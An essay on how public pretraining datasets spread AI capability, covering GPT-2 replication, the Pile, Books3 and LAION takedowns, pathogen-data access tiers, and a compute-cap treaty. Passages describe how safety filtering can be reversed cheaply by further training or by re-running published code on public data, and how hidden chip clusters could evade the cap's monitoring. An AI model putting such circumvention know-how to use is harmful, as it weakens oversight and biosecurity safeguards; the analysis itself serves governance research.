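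OpenAI's example persuaded some groups to hold back. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Leahy later became one of the Pile's authors. The Brown group published its version in August 2019, partly to prove that it could be done, and that one release was enough to end the arrangement. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" no longer worked, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions.

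### Substitutes for GPT-3's and LLaMA's data

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without the training data. EleutherAI, a group of mostly software engineers and hobbyists, formed that July to make a public equivalent of GPT-3. It released the Pile on December 31, with a paper by twelve authors. The Pile holds about as much text as GPT-3 was trained on, roughly 300 billion tokens, but it is a different mixture, and nobody knows how close it came in quality to GPT-3's data. Gao and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to train a model of GPT-3's size on the Pile, which would have been the obvious test.

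EleutherAI's largest model trained on the Pile, released in 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In May of that year, Meta released a 175-billion-parameter model trained partly on text from the Pile. The Pile, a substitute for GPT-3's training data, appeared seven months after GPT-3, while a downloadable model of the same size took two years and required a large company's chips.

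The reconstruction of LLaMA's data went faster. Meta's February 2023 paper described each of seven sources in about a paragraph, and Together released its reconstruction, RedPajama-V1, about seven weeks later. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the gaps the team had to fill. For example, Meta hadn't said which Common Crawl snapshots it used or given details of a classifier it had trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. The team chose five snapshots and trained their own classifier, with a cutoff that left about as much web text as Meta had. Their dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with about 1.4 trillion in Meta's.

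They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, as Meta had. It scored 4.1 points below LLaMA 7B on HELM, a set of 16 test scenarios. Differences in the data probably explain only part of that gap. The team trained on Summit, a US government supercomputer with older chips, whose number format forced them to use a lower learning rate. The model also fell behind only on tests that compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers, and did about as well as the other models when it had to write out an answer.

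The Brown students and the RedPajama team both worked from published descriptions, and even a very short one can help. Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu about six weeks after Microsoft's Phi-3 paper mentioned filtering by educational level. OpenAI said almost nothing about GPT-4's training set, and nobody claims to have rebuilt it. Public web datasets kept improving anyway, but curators had to learn for themselves what worked through long, expensive experiments like the ones behind FineWeb.

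These cases also make rebuilding look easier than it is, because people remember the datasets that somebody copied. DeepMind described its MassiveText collection in 2021, and other teams borrowed its filtering rules, but no widely used public copy of the whole collection followed. Working from a description takes more skill than downloading files. Leahy had been given Google's chips to work with, but in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he describes having to solve undocumented problems with them by trial and error.

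### Books3 and the Pile

OpenAI listed two book collections, Books1 and Books2, among GPT-3's sources without saying what was in them. Shawn Presser, a co-author of the Pile, responded with Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a private file-sharing site called Bibliotik. It made up about an eighth of the Pile.

In summer 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, sent a takedown notice to The Eye, the volunteer archive that hosted Books3. The Eye removed the dataset, and the Pile's official download went offline too. Hugging Face disabled access to Books3, and Weber and colleagues removed it from RedPajama.

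By the time of the takedown, the Pile had been public for two and a half years. People still shared the full version over BitTorrent, and a Hugging Face user posted a version without Books3 and four other collections with doubtful rights, which kept about 77% of the text. Apple's OpenELM models, trained partly on the Pile, came out the following spring. A notice to a host doesn't remove copies that people already have, and Apple may well have downloaded its copy before the takedown.

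The legal pressure had more effect on new datasets. EleutherAI published the Pile within six months of forming. Its openly licensed successor, the Common Pile, took two years and twelve partner organisations. EleutherAI says automatic tools for identifying licences weren't reliable enough, so the team consulted lawyers and checked many sources by hand. The Common Pile is also about ten times larger, so the licensing work doesn't account for all the extra time.

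The slower route produced a dataset, the Common Pile, that did about as well as the original Pile but worse than FineWeb in EleutherAI's tests with 1.7-billion-parameter models. EleutherAI attributes FineWeb's lead to its much larger starting pool of text, which allows stricter filtering. Copyright law, which isn't meant to prevent capable public datasets, slowed one careful publisher and changed what it used, but didn't stop it from releasing one.

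### LAION-5B

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to online images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline at once.

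LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.5 million, using lists of known child sexual abuse material supplied by child-protection organisations. LAION urged people with old copies to switch to the new version but couldn't force them to, and models already trained on the old version were unaffected.

The withdrawal therefore interrupted LAION's own distribution for eight months, after which LAION re-released nearly all of the dataset. This was reasonable because the aim was to remove illegal material. A state that wanted to limit capability would have to keep the other five billion links offline too, and the publisher would have no reason of its own to help.

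### How long retracted datasets stay in use

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied two image-recognition datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. MS-Celeb-1M is a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC is video of people on Duke University's campus. The creators withdrew both in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the images.

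Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or its derivatives. In that sample, papers from 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the other papers were similar, that suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses that year, after the withdrawals. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds because they know of no systematic way to find every derivative. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal.

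After MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were withdrawn, Peng and colleagues found the original MS-Celeb-1M on two public archives but couldn't find the original DukeMTMC. Researchers still used DukeMTMC more often than MS-Celeb-1M, because two derived datasets containing its images remained online. Pretraining datasets also have derivatives. SlimPajama is a cleaned version of RedPajama-V1, and Dolma includes parts of RedPajama-V1, so if Together deleted RedPajama, much of its text would remain available in other datasets.

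Licence restrictions often weren't passed on either. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but only 3 of 21 code repositories offering models trained on it repeated that restriction.

Some researchers may not have known anything was wrong. Microsoft told a reporter it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites an earlier case study of six prominent retractions, for three of which the creators gave no reason.

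*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) uses the term "zombie datasets" for datasets that keep circulating after they are withdrawn. A publicly announced ban would at least remove the confusion.

The counts don't show how much the datasets would have been used without the withdrawals. Image researchers also had a special reason to keep using old data, since they needed the same test images to compare their results with earlier ones. A developer training a language model would usually prefer the newest text, so an old corpus should fall out of use sooner once something better is public.

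### Whether publication can be undone

A publisher can release a withheld dataset later but can't recall a published one. Nobody keeps a list of who has copies, so a government couldn't confirm that a recall had worked. If it's unclear how dangerous a release would be, the inability to undo it is a good reason to wait.

Withholding a dataset keeps the choice open only until someone else publishes an equivalent. OpenAI withheld WebText, and two students published an equivalent less than three months later. A release also makes permanent only the improvement over what people can already download. FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC can't be recalled, so another English web corpus of similar quality adds very little that anyone would later want to recall. The argument for waiting is much stronger for a dataset well ahead of the public ones, or for a kind of data that isn't public yet.

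A ban could also be useful without recalling datasets that are already public. In a small-scale experiment, Patel and Han found that better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 1.51 a year. If that rate continued in private while public datasets stood still for three years, people using the public ones would need about 3.4 times as much computing for the same score as someone with the newest data. The real gap could be much smaller, since the rate comes from small models and curators may already have made the easiest gains.

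Old datasets would also lose their maintainers. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that curating, documenting and hosting a dataset take continuing work. A torrent can preserve FineWeb as it is today, but that doesn't mean anyone will add new crawls or fix mistakes. The preserved copy would still be good enough to train on, though, and a developer with more chips could get more out of it than anyone can now.

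### What enforcement by states would change

The teams that rebuilt withheld datasets worked openly and had help from major institutions. Google donated the computing for OpenGPT-2, and the RedPajama models were trained on a US government supercomputer. If states enforced an agreement to restrict such datasets, neither Google nor the US government would be likely to help, and large hosts such as Hugging Face would probably refuse the files. Someone could still rebuild a dataset in private, but other developers would have to repeat the work or find a secret supplier. At most, a ban could realistically stop rebuilt datasets from being shared openly, which would matter most to small teams without their own curators.

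Legal risk clearly influences organisations with something to lose. LAION withdrew its dataset immediately over material that is a crime to possess, and publishers dropped Books3 when rights holders complained. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The academics who kept using DukeMTMC faced no comparable threat. These cases differ in many other ways, but they suggest that penalties would deter companies and universities much better than a quiet withdrawal does. Anonymous users of file-sharing networks would be harder to deter.

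States could also restrict the descriptions and raw material that people need to rebuild a dataset. Reddit has already made one method harder by cutting off the public archive of posts that the Brown students used. But Common Crawl remains open, and anyone who has downloaded parts of it can keep processing them. A ban on publishing datasets that still let researchers describe new filters in papers would preserve much of what made it possible to build RedPajama in seven weeks.

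The agreement would also need nearly every capable country to join. In 2019, more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 and were withholding their models, but one release ended that restraint. Similarly, a single laboratory in a country outside the agreement could publish a new dataset, and developers everywhere could copy it before any government could object.

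## How publication norms handle datasets that add capability

For now, the people who make a dataset usually decide for themselves whether to publish it. They have established practices for handling consent, copyright, privacy and harmful content, but these don't cover how much more capable the data will make other people's models. The Pile paper did consider this effect, and the dataset was published anyway.

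Publishers can also restrict only part of a dataset, either by filtering out hazardous material or by limiting the most dangerous data to approved users. The evidence for both approaches comes mainly from biology and medicine, where a small part of the data contains most of the knowledge that researchers want to control.

### What publishers check

In the Pile paper, Gao and colleagues complained that nobody who built a dataset for very large language models had seriously documented it. They adopted two existing templates: the datasheet, a standard list of questions about how and why someone made a dataset, and the data statement, a similar form for language data. They preferred to document worrying material and leave it in, because text unsuitable for one purpose may be fine for another, though they did exclude several candidate sources.

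Much of the documentation deals with offensive content and bias. Gao and colleagues ran a program that flags profanity, and counted which words appear near "he" and "she" and near the names of religions and racial groups. They also checked whether their use of each source complied with the host's terms of service and whether the authors had consented. Five of the 22 sources met neither standard. They kept all five, arguing that these collections already circulated so widely that including them did little further harm. However, they had created one of the five, a set of YouTube subtitles, themselves.

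Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) published *Datasheet for the Pile* about a year after the dataset itself. They give the dataset's purpose as training large language models, and name GPT-J, Jurassic-1 and Wu Dao among the models already trained on it. In response to a question about other possible uses, they say, for example, that combining the Stack Exchange and GitHub portions might let researchers create "self-diagnosing and self-repairing models". In these answers, they present capability as a reason to use the dataset.

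Current practice is stricter about rights than about capability. Besides honouring website owners' opt-outs, the Apertus team removed personal data from the text for its first models. Xu and colleagues list manual tests of Apertus 1.5 before release, covering subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and offensive hacking. Anyone who downloads the finished models must first accept an acceptable-use policy, but the training datasets are openly available. Restricting the models rather than the data is reasonable, since the weights can be used immediately and most of the data was already public. However, the team's hazard tests don't cover models that others could train on the same text.

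Suppose a team doubled FineWeb's compute multiplier by selecting a subset of its pages. The new dataset would come from the same websites, carry the same licence and contain the same kinds of personal data, so it would get the same result as FineWeb on every one of these checks.

A publisher could easily add a check for capability, because the measurements often exist already. FineWeb-Edu's multiplier on MMLU, for example, comes from results that its makers published as a reason to use the dataset. But publishers haven't agreed on what to do with such a number.

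### The Pile authors' argument about timelines

Gao and colleagues devoted a short section to the worry that their dataset, the Pile, could hasten the arrival of AI systems more capable than people. They fairly described the concern that speeding up the development of such systems may be a mistake until somebody knows how to make them reliably serve human interests. They gave three replies, then wrote that they "accept the reality that the Pile could potentially accelerate AI timelines".

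EleutherAI's first reply is that competition, curiosity and cultural diversity make it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to halt a technology. That may be true of AI research as a whole, but EleutherAI was deciding whether to publish one dataset, and a dataset can make a development happen sooner even if nobody could have prevented it.

A better version of this reply is that somebody else would soon have published something similar. The quick appearance of OpenWebText partly supports this. But the Pile paper explains why the existing alternatives weren't good enough. Google's C4 took so much computing to prepare that its maintainers recommended a cloud service, and the English part of CC-100 was much smaller than the Pile. Gao and colleagues also counted 14 of their 22 sources as new datasets. The more the Pile improved on what people already had, the harder it is to argue that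 publishing it made no difference.

The second reply is that AI development is experimental, so people can solve the alignment problem only through development, testing and "(hopefully non-existential) failure". This is a good reason to let safety researchers work with capable models, but a weaker reason to want those models sooner. If the models arrive a year earlier, safety researchers can start studying them a year earlier, but the next generation probably arrives earlier too. The reply therefore depends on whether a public dataset speeds up safety work more than it speeds up everything else, and the authors offered no estimate of that. They also concede a lot with the words in brackets, because trial and error works when people can recover from the errors, and many who want to slow AI development worry about an error that nobody could recover from.

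The third reply is that powerful models will need to be able to read morally objectionable material without repeating it. This is relevant to choosing text for a dataset but has no obvious connection to timelines.

Gao and colleagues hoped their documentation would encourage later researchers to be careful about alignment. It may have, but good documentation also makes a dataset easier to train on.

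The Pile paper includes some evidence about added capability in an earlier section, but doesn't use it in this discussion. The researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 GB samples of the Pile, CC-100 and raw Common Crawl text. On unseen biomedical papers, the Pile model needed 0.63 bits to encode each byte of text, against 1.13 for CC-100 and 0.91 for raw Common Crawl (fewer bits mean better predictions). This test favours the Pile, which contains biomedical papers. On LAMBADA, where a model has to guess the last word of a passage, the Pile model scored 50.1% and the CC-100 model 49.7%.

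In hindsight, the quality of the Pile's text probably didn't speed up AI progress much, since the dataset did poorly in Patel and Han's comparison. The Pile was useful largely because it was ready to use, which is presumably why Microsoft and NVIDIA took so much of it in 2021. The authors may therefore have been right that the risk was acceptable, but their three replies don't establish that.

They deserve credit for raising the issue at all. One of them, Connor Leahy, had already faced a similar decision over his copy of GPT-2, but the worry then was that people would misuse the model itself. That argument doesn't carry over easily to a dataset, which can't write spam but can be used to train new models.

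### Filtering out hazardous text

The Pile paper also called cleaning the training text an unproductive way to prevent offensive output. Five years later, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested text removal for a different purpose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) examined whether a model that had never read about a dangerous subject would stay ignorant of it once its weights were public and anyone could train it further.

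The researchers used a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio as a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on related subjects. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained two or more of those terms. The strict version of the filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training text. For the final stage of training, they also tried a looser version, in which a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept some of them. That cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

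The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialist text. Each run took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The team trained one model on unfiltered text for comparison. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, less than 1% of the compute used for training.

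The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the stand-in questions, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better when given all the options at once, perhaps because multiple-choice questions contain clues to the answer. The team had already dropped the questions that other models could guess, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test.

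#### The cost of undoing a filter

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. But 305 million tokens is only about one for every 1,800 in the original training run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable text could reverse the protection for less than $100.

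O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but expect the text to be harder to obtain. The WMDP documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. If they are right, a filter protects a model only as long as the removed material, or something equivalent, is hard to get.

Maiwald and colleagues' experiment shows how much viral protein data could help an attacker. They trained protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of this reduction was for one family of viruses, and filtering had almost no effect for some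 other families.

Further training on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 H100-hours and cost $47 to $79. This training used 0.2% to 0.4% as much compute as pretraining, estimated with C = 6ND (compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens). The cost rose with model size, so it might be higher for much larger models.

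More precise filters can work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models trained on FineWeb-Edu. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which their models were too small to show. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, deleting whole documents made training about 30 times less compute-efficient on medical text, while deleting only the medical words and phrases made it 7,000 times less efficient. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

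Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a training step that pushes a model away from the unwanted knowledge. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered one. But because the step is part of training, a dataset's publisher can only recommend it, and whoever trains the model can skip it.

#### What a filtered release achieves

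A filtered public dataset would mainly affect developers who don't care whether their model knows about the removed subject. Their models would lack this knowledge without any filtering on their part, and anyone who later downloaded one and wanted the knowledge would have to add it back. The filter wouldn't stop a developer who wants the missing text, because most of it remains in Common Crawl and older datasets.

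It's also hard to hide what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but held back their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", presumably the documents they removed. DCLM is public, so a reader could run the published code on it and recover much the same documents. Deleting individual words has a similar weakness if each record still includes the original page's web address, as FineWeb's records do.

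Filtered models can also use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the forbidden subject well in a test where the prompt included the relevant passage. They conclude that filtering needs to be combined with other safeguards, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can behave badly without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can remove. If so, EleutherAI's old view about offensive text and its new results on biology could both be right.

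### Access tiers for pathogen data

Because anyone who has the missing data can easily undo a filter, some researchers want to control that data directly. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data. Two of the researchers behind the proposal also worked on the protein study.

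| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | anything not listed below | open | optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | managed | access logs, download limits, checks for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | how viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | users with verified identities | hardware keys, watermarks |
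| BDL-3 | what makes viruses from families likely to infect people transmissible, severe or hard to treat | approval for each use | secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | how variants from families with human pandemic potential become worse than known strains | screening in advance | secure research environment with stronger identity checks |

Nearly all biological data would remain open at BDL-0. At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and take away only checked results. For the most hazardous data, they couldn't take away the weights of models they trained. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for large AI training runs.

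The proposal covers only newly created data, so it avoids having to recall what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules that bind private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. They don't think the US National Institutes of Health should be the long-term regulator, because it funds much of the research it would judge. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The deadline and appeals are meant to address complaints about existing data committees, which can take months and sometimes make decisions that scientists find arbitrary.

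The tiers are still hypotheses. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older rules for relying on what a researcher "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions use the same phrase. They expect the board to turn the definitions into objective rules about particular virus families, types of measurement and amounts of data. They also assume that a model can acquire an ability only from closely related data. If models can learn dangerous skills from ordinary genome sequences, the tiers would need revision.

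*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, places the tiers alongside other safeguards, including tests before release and limits on publishing weights. Controlled access to text also exists on a small scale. People must register to download the 24,453 WMDP documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for their filter.

### Whether these methods work for general web text

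In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out more than 8% of the documents and saw no drop in unrelated skills. That makes this kind of filter attractive for reducing a specific danger, but it is a problem for someone worried about overall capability. A version of FineWeb-Edu without its virology pages would presumably save a developer almost as much of the computing needed to reach a given score on most tests as the full version does, so publishing it could contribute nearly as much to general AI progress.

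A publisher also could not find and remove the pages that make a model generally capable, because models learn general skills from fragments scattered across the text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Removing a broad skill from one dataset also does little when other datasets supply it. FineWeb, for example, contains little computer code, but other datasets provide it.

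The only filtering choice that would clearly lower general capability is to release the text without the final selection of good pages. That selection produced a large gain in the DataComp-LM contest. However, leaving it out would also mean withholding the researchers' main finding.

Access tiers depend on conditions that web text doesn't meet. Laboratories produce pathogen measurements slowly and at considerable cost, relatively few people need them, and each kind of measurement relates to a fairly specific ability. Anyone can download Common Crawl, and thousands of people have ordinary reasons to train a language model. Many technical controls also work by detecting or preventing bulk downloads. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend download limits where research doesn't need bulk access, but pretraining a large model requires trillions of tokens.

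A trusted research environment could in principle hold web text too. Its operator would need enough chips for everyone's training runs and would have to decide which trained models users could take out. That would amount to licensing model training, a much larger task than controlling a set of files.

Delay is also harder to justify for general text. It makes most sense when people can use the time to reduce the risk, as OpenAI intended with its staged release of GPT-2. By similar reasoning, Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and public health officials then need the data quickly. A general web dataset has no particular flaw to fix before release. A delay would help if safety research or regulation advanced faster than AI capability in the meantime, but the publisher has little influence over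 that.

#### Releasing a sample

Limiting the amount of text may suit general datasets better than limiting its subject. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, then N = D/20, and C = 6ND becomes

C = 0.3D²

Suppose a publisher releases a sample of 30 billion tokens. With about four useful passes through the text, the effective amount of training data (D) is 120 billion tokens and the training compute (C) is about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is slightly more compute than the FineWeb team used for each model in its FineWeb-Edu comparison, so other researchers could check most of the published findings. But a developer who wanted to train on 10 trillion tokens would have to repeat the sample more than 300 times.

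Releasing only a sample of a dataset would do little to limit the spread of capability if the dataset is an ordinary selection of web pages. A recipient could train a classifier to recognise similar text and run it over Common Crawl, or just use one of the large datasets already available. It would work better for text that isn't on the web, such as licensed archives or a large collection written by an unreleased model. It might also work for answers that companies pay experts to write, though even a small sample of these may be valuable because later training stages need far less data.

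The access tiers could also suit these kinds of data, which are new, expensive to make and not yet public. The proposed independent board would be useful more widely, because the people who build a dataset now also write its datasheet and judge whether its benefits outweigh its risks. A reviewer with no stake in the release could at least ask for the dataset's compute multiplier over the best public alternative and hold back datasets whose multiplier exceeds some limit.

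Such a limit would be easy to dispute, because a multiplier depends on model size and the test used. FineWeb-Edu's gain was large on MMLU but small across all the team's tests, so the choice of test could determine whether a reviewer approved the dataset.

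## What continued publication would do to a limit on training compute

Some people who fear advanced AI want governments to limit the computing used in any one training run, a rule known as a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty built around such a cap, written by members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Public datasets matter to a compute cap because they supply text for the training runs it still allows, and better text makes those runs produce more capable models.

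### The limits in the MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and they would try to bring in nearly every other country. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it beforehand, give inspectors access to the code and training data, and get approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Anyone could do a smaller run without permission.

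A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By the formula C = 6ND, the Swiss team used about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to add 4 trillion tokens to its smaller Apertus model, which would exceed the limit if the model predated the agreement. The team could still have trained the original version from scratch, under monitoring, for 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Soofi S, at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, would also have been legal. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

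Members would enforce the limits by moving every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming speeds they call realistic but optimistic. At the pace of the largest tier in the DataComp-LM contest, the chips would take about 16 days and four and a half years.

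### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues argue that a fixed limit becomes less effective every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. They use Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. Inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control over capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and only about 1,000 two years later. If that trend continued, a single H100 would be enough by about 2030. Scher and colleagues fear that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

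Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that this creates two problems. Developers in monitored facilities could train dangerous models without exceeding the limit, so governments would have to lower it. Other people could train such models on small, unmonitored clusters. Barnett cites efficiency gains of 3 to 60 times a year and rates continued progress of this kind as almost impossible to reverse. He also co-wrote the draft, and all three papers rely on Ho and colleagues' estimate, so they aren't independent evidence that the threefold rate is right.

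A cap would probably also slow these efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of them to methods that work better as training runs grow. For small runs, they estimate a total gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. New inventions could still cause sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimate cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

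### How much text a permitted run needs

At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 0.3D², which can be rearranged to give the number of tokens for a given amount of computing:

D = √(C / 0.3)

The table applies this to both limits. Its last row is for a developer who trains a smaller model on far more text.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens needed | Passes through FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 9 billion | 180 billion | 0.01 |
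| 10²⁴ FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.12 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, small model | 7 billion | 24 trillion | 1.6 |

Even the Pile, with roughly 300 billion tokens, has enough text for the run at the lower limit. FineWeb has about eight times as much text as the 91-billion-parameter model needs, and the strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu would be enough if the model trained on it one and a half times.

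The 7-billion-parameter model needs more text than FineWeb contains, but the developer could repeat some of it or add other public datasets. Marin's pool alone, about 23 trillion tokens after deduplication, would nearly cover the run. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating data can make training less compute-efficient, though the largest model in that study had only 344 million parameters. If four passes are about as good as fresh text, as Muennighoff and colleagues found, FineWeb alone would be too small at 10²⁴ FLOP only for models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters.

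Enough text is already public to supply the training runs this cap would permit, so a government that adopted the cap and stopped new releases would only keep those runs from getting better text. German, and presumably many smaller languages, are exceptions because good text in them is still scarce. Runs well above 10²⁴ FLOP are more likely to run out of text, but the cap would ban them anyway.

### How far better text would stretch the limits

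The upper limit is 100 times the lower one. If the computing needed for a given score falls by a factor of g each year, the time until a run at the lower limit matches one at today's upper limit is

t = ln(100) / ln(g)

In their experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han measured a yearly gain from data alone of g = 1.51, which makes t 11 years. If g is 3, t is about 4 years. The table also gives other estimates, along with the time until a run at the upper limit matches one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

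| Yearly gain | What it describes | Years until 10²² FLOP matches today's 10²⁴ | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | better model recipes, Patel and Han | 21 | 11 |
| 1.51 | better data, Patel and Han | 11 | 5.6 |
| 3 | all pretraining progress, Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | all training progress, best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 2 | 1 |

The change at the lower limit may matter less than it seems. After 11 years, someone with 16 chips could train a model as good as today's 10²⁴-FLOP models in about a week, without telling anyone. But people can already download models of that kind. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with open weights. An unmonitored run creates a new danger only if it produces a better model than those already available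 to download.

The change at the upper limit is more worrying. Within six years, better data alone would let a legal run match one ten times its size. Inspectors would at least know about that run and could pause it.

The 11-year figure also depends on people obeying the lower limit. Sixteen hidden H100s running for a year would do between a fifth and a half of 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on how efficiently the owner used them. Better data would make up the shortfall in roughly two to four years.

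#### The assumptions behind these figures

All of these figures assume that progress continues at a constant rate. Better data gave a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and the 11-year calculation assumes a further 100-fold gain. It also assumes that curators keep publishing their best work and that a gain on Patel and Han's fairly easy tests carries over to the abilities that governments worry about.

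The largest uncertainty is scale. Patel and Han's biggest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the lower limit, and other experiments suggest that strict filtering helps less as runs get bigger. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked the pages in Nemotron-CC by how well they matched a set of target tests, then trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. The top 3% worked best for small runs, but looser selections overtook it as compute grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough compute, training without any filter worked best, and large models even benefited from text that curators would normally call poor.

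That second result comes from experiments where computing was plentiful and text was scarce. Under the cap, computing would be scarce and text plentiful, at least for a 91-billion-parameter model that needs an eighth of FineWeb. In the Nemotron-CC experiments, the move towards looser filtering was also much more gradual when the model's size stayed fixed and only the amount of text increased. Many developers under a cap would probably train that way. The small-scale figure is therefore likely to be more accurate for capped runs than for today's frontier runs, but nobody has measured it at 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP.

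A research proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, would test old and new data at several scales. It argues that data governance matters more to any plan for slowing AI if data alone turns out to bring large gains.

#### What stopping new releases would gain

Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year from data and recipes, which would close the 100-fold gap in about 10 years. Recipes alone would take 21 years. If total progress is instead threefold a year and data contributes a factor of 1.51, removing the data gain leaves a factor of 2, and the gap closes in 6.7 years rather than 4.2. Stopping releases might therefore delay the closing of the gap by between two and a half and eleven years.

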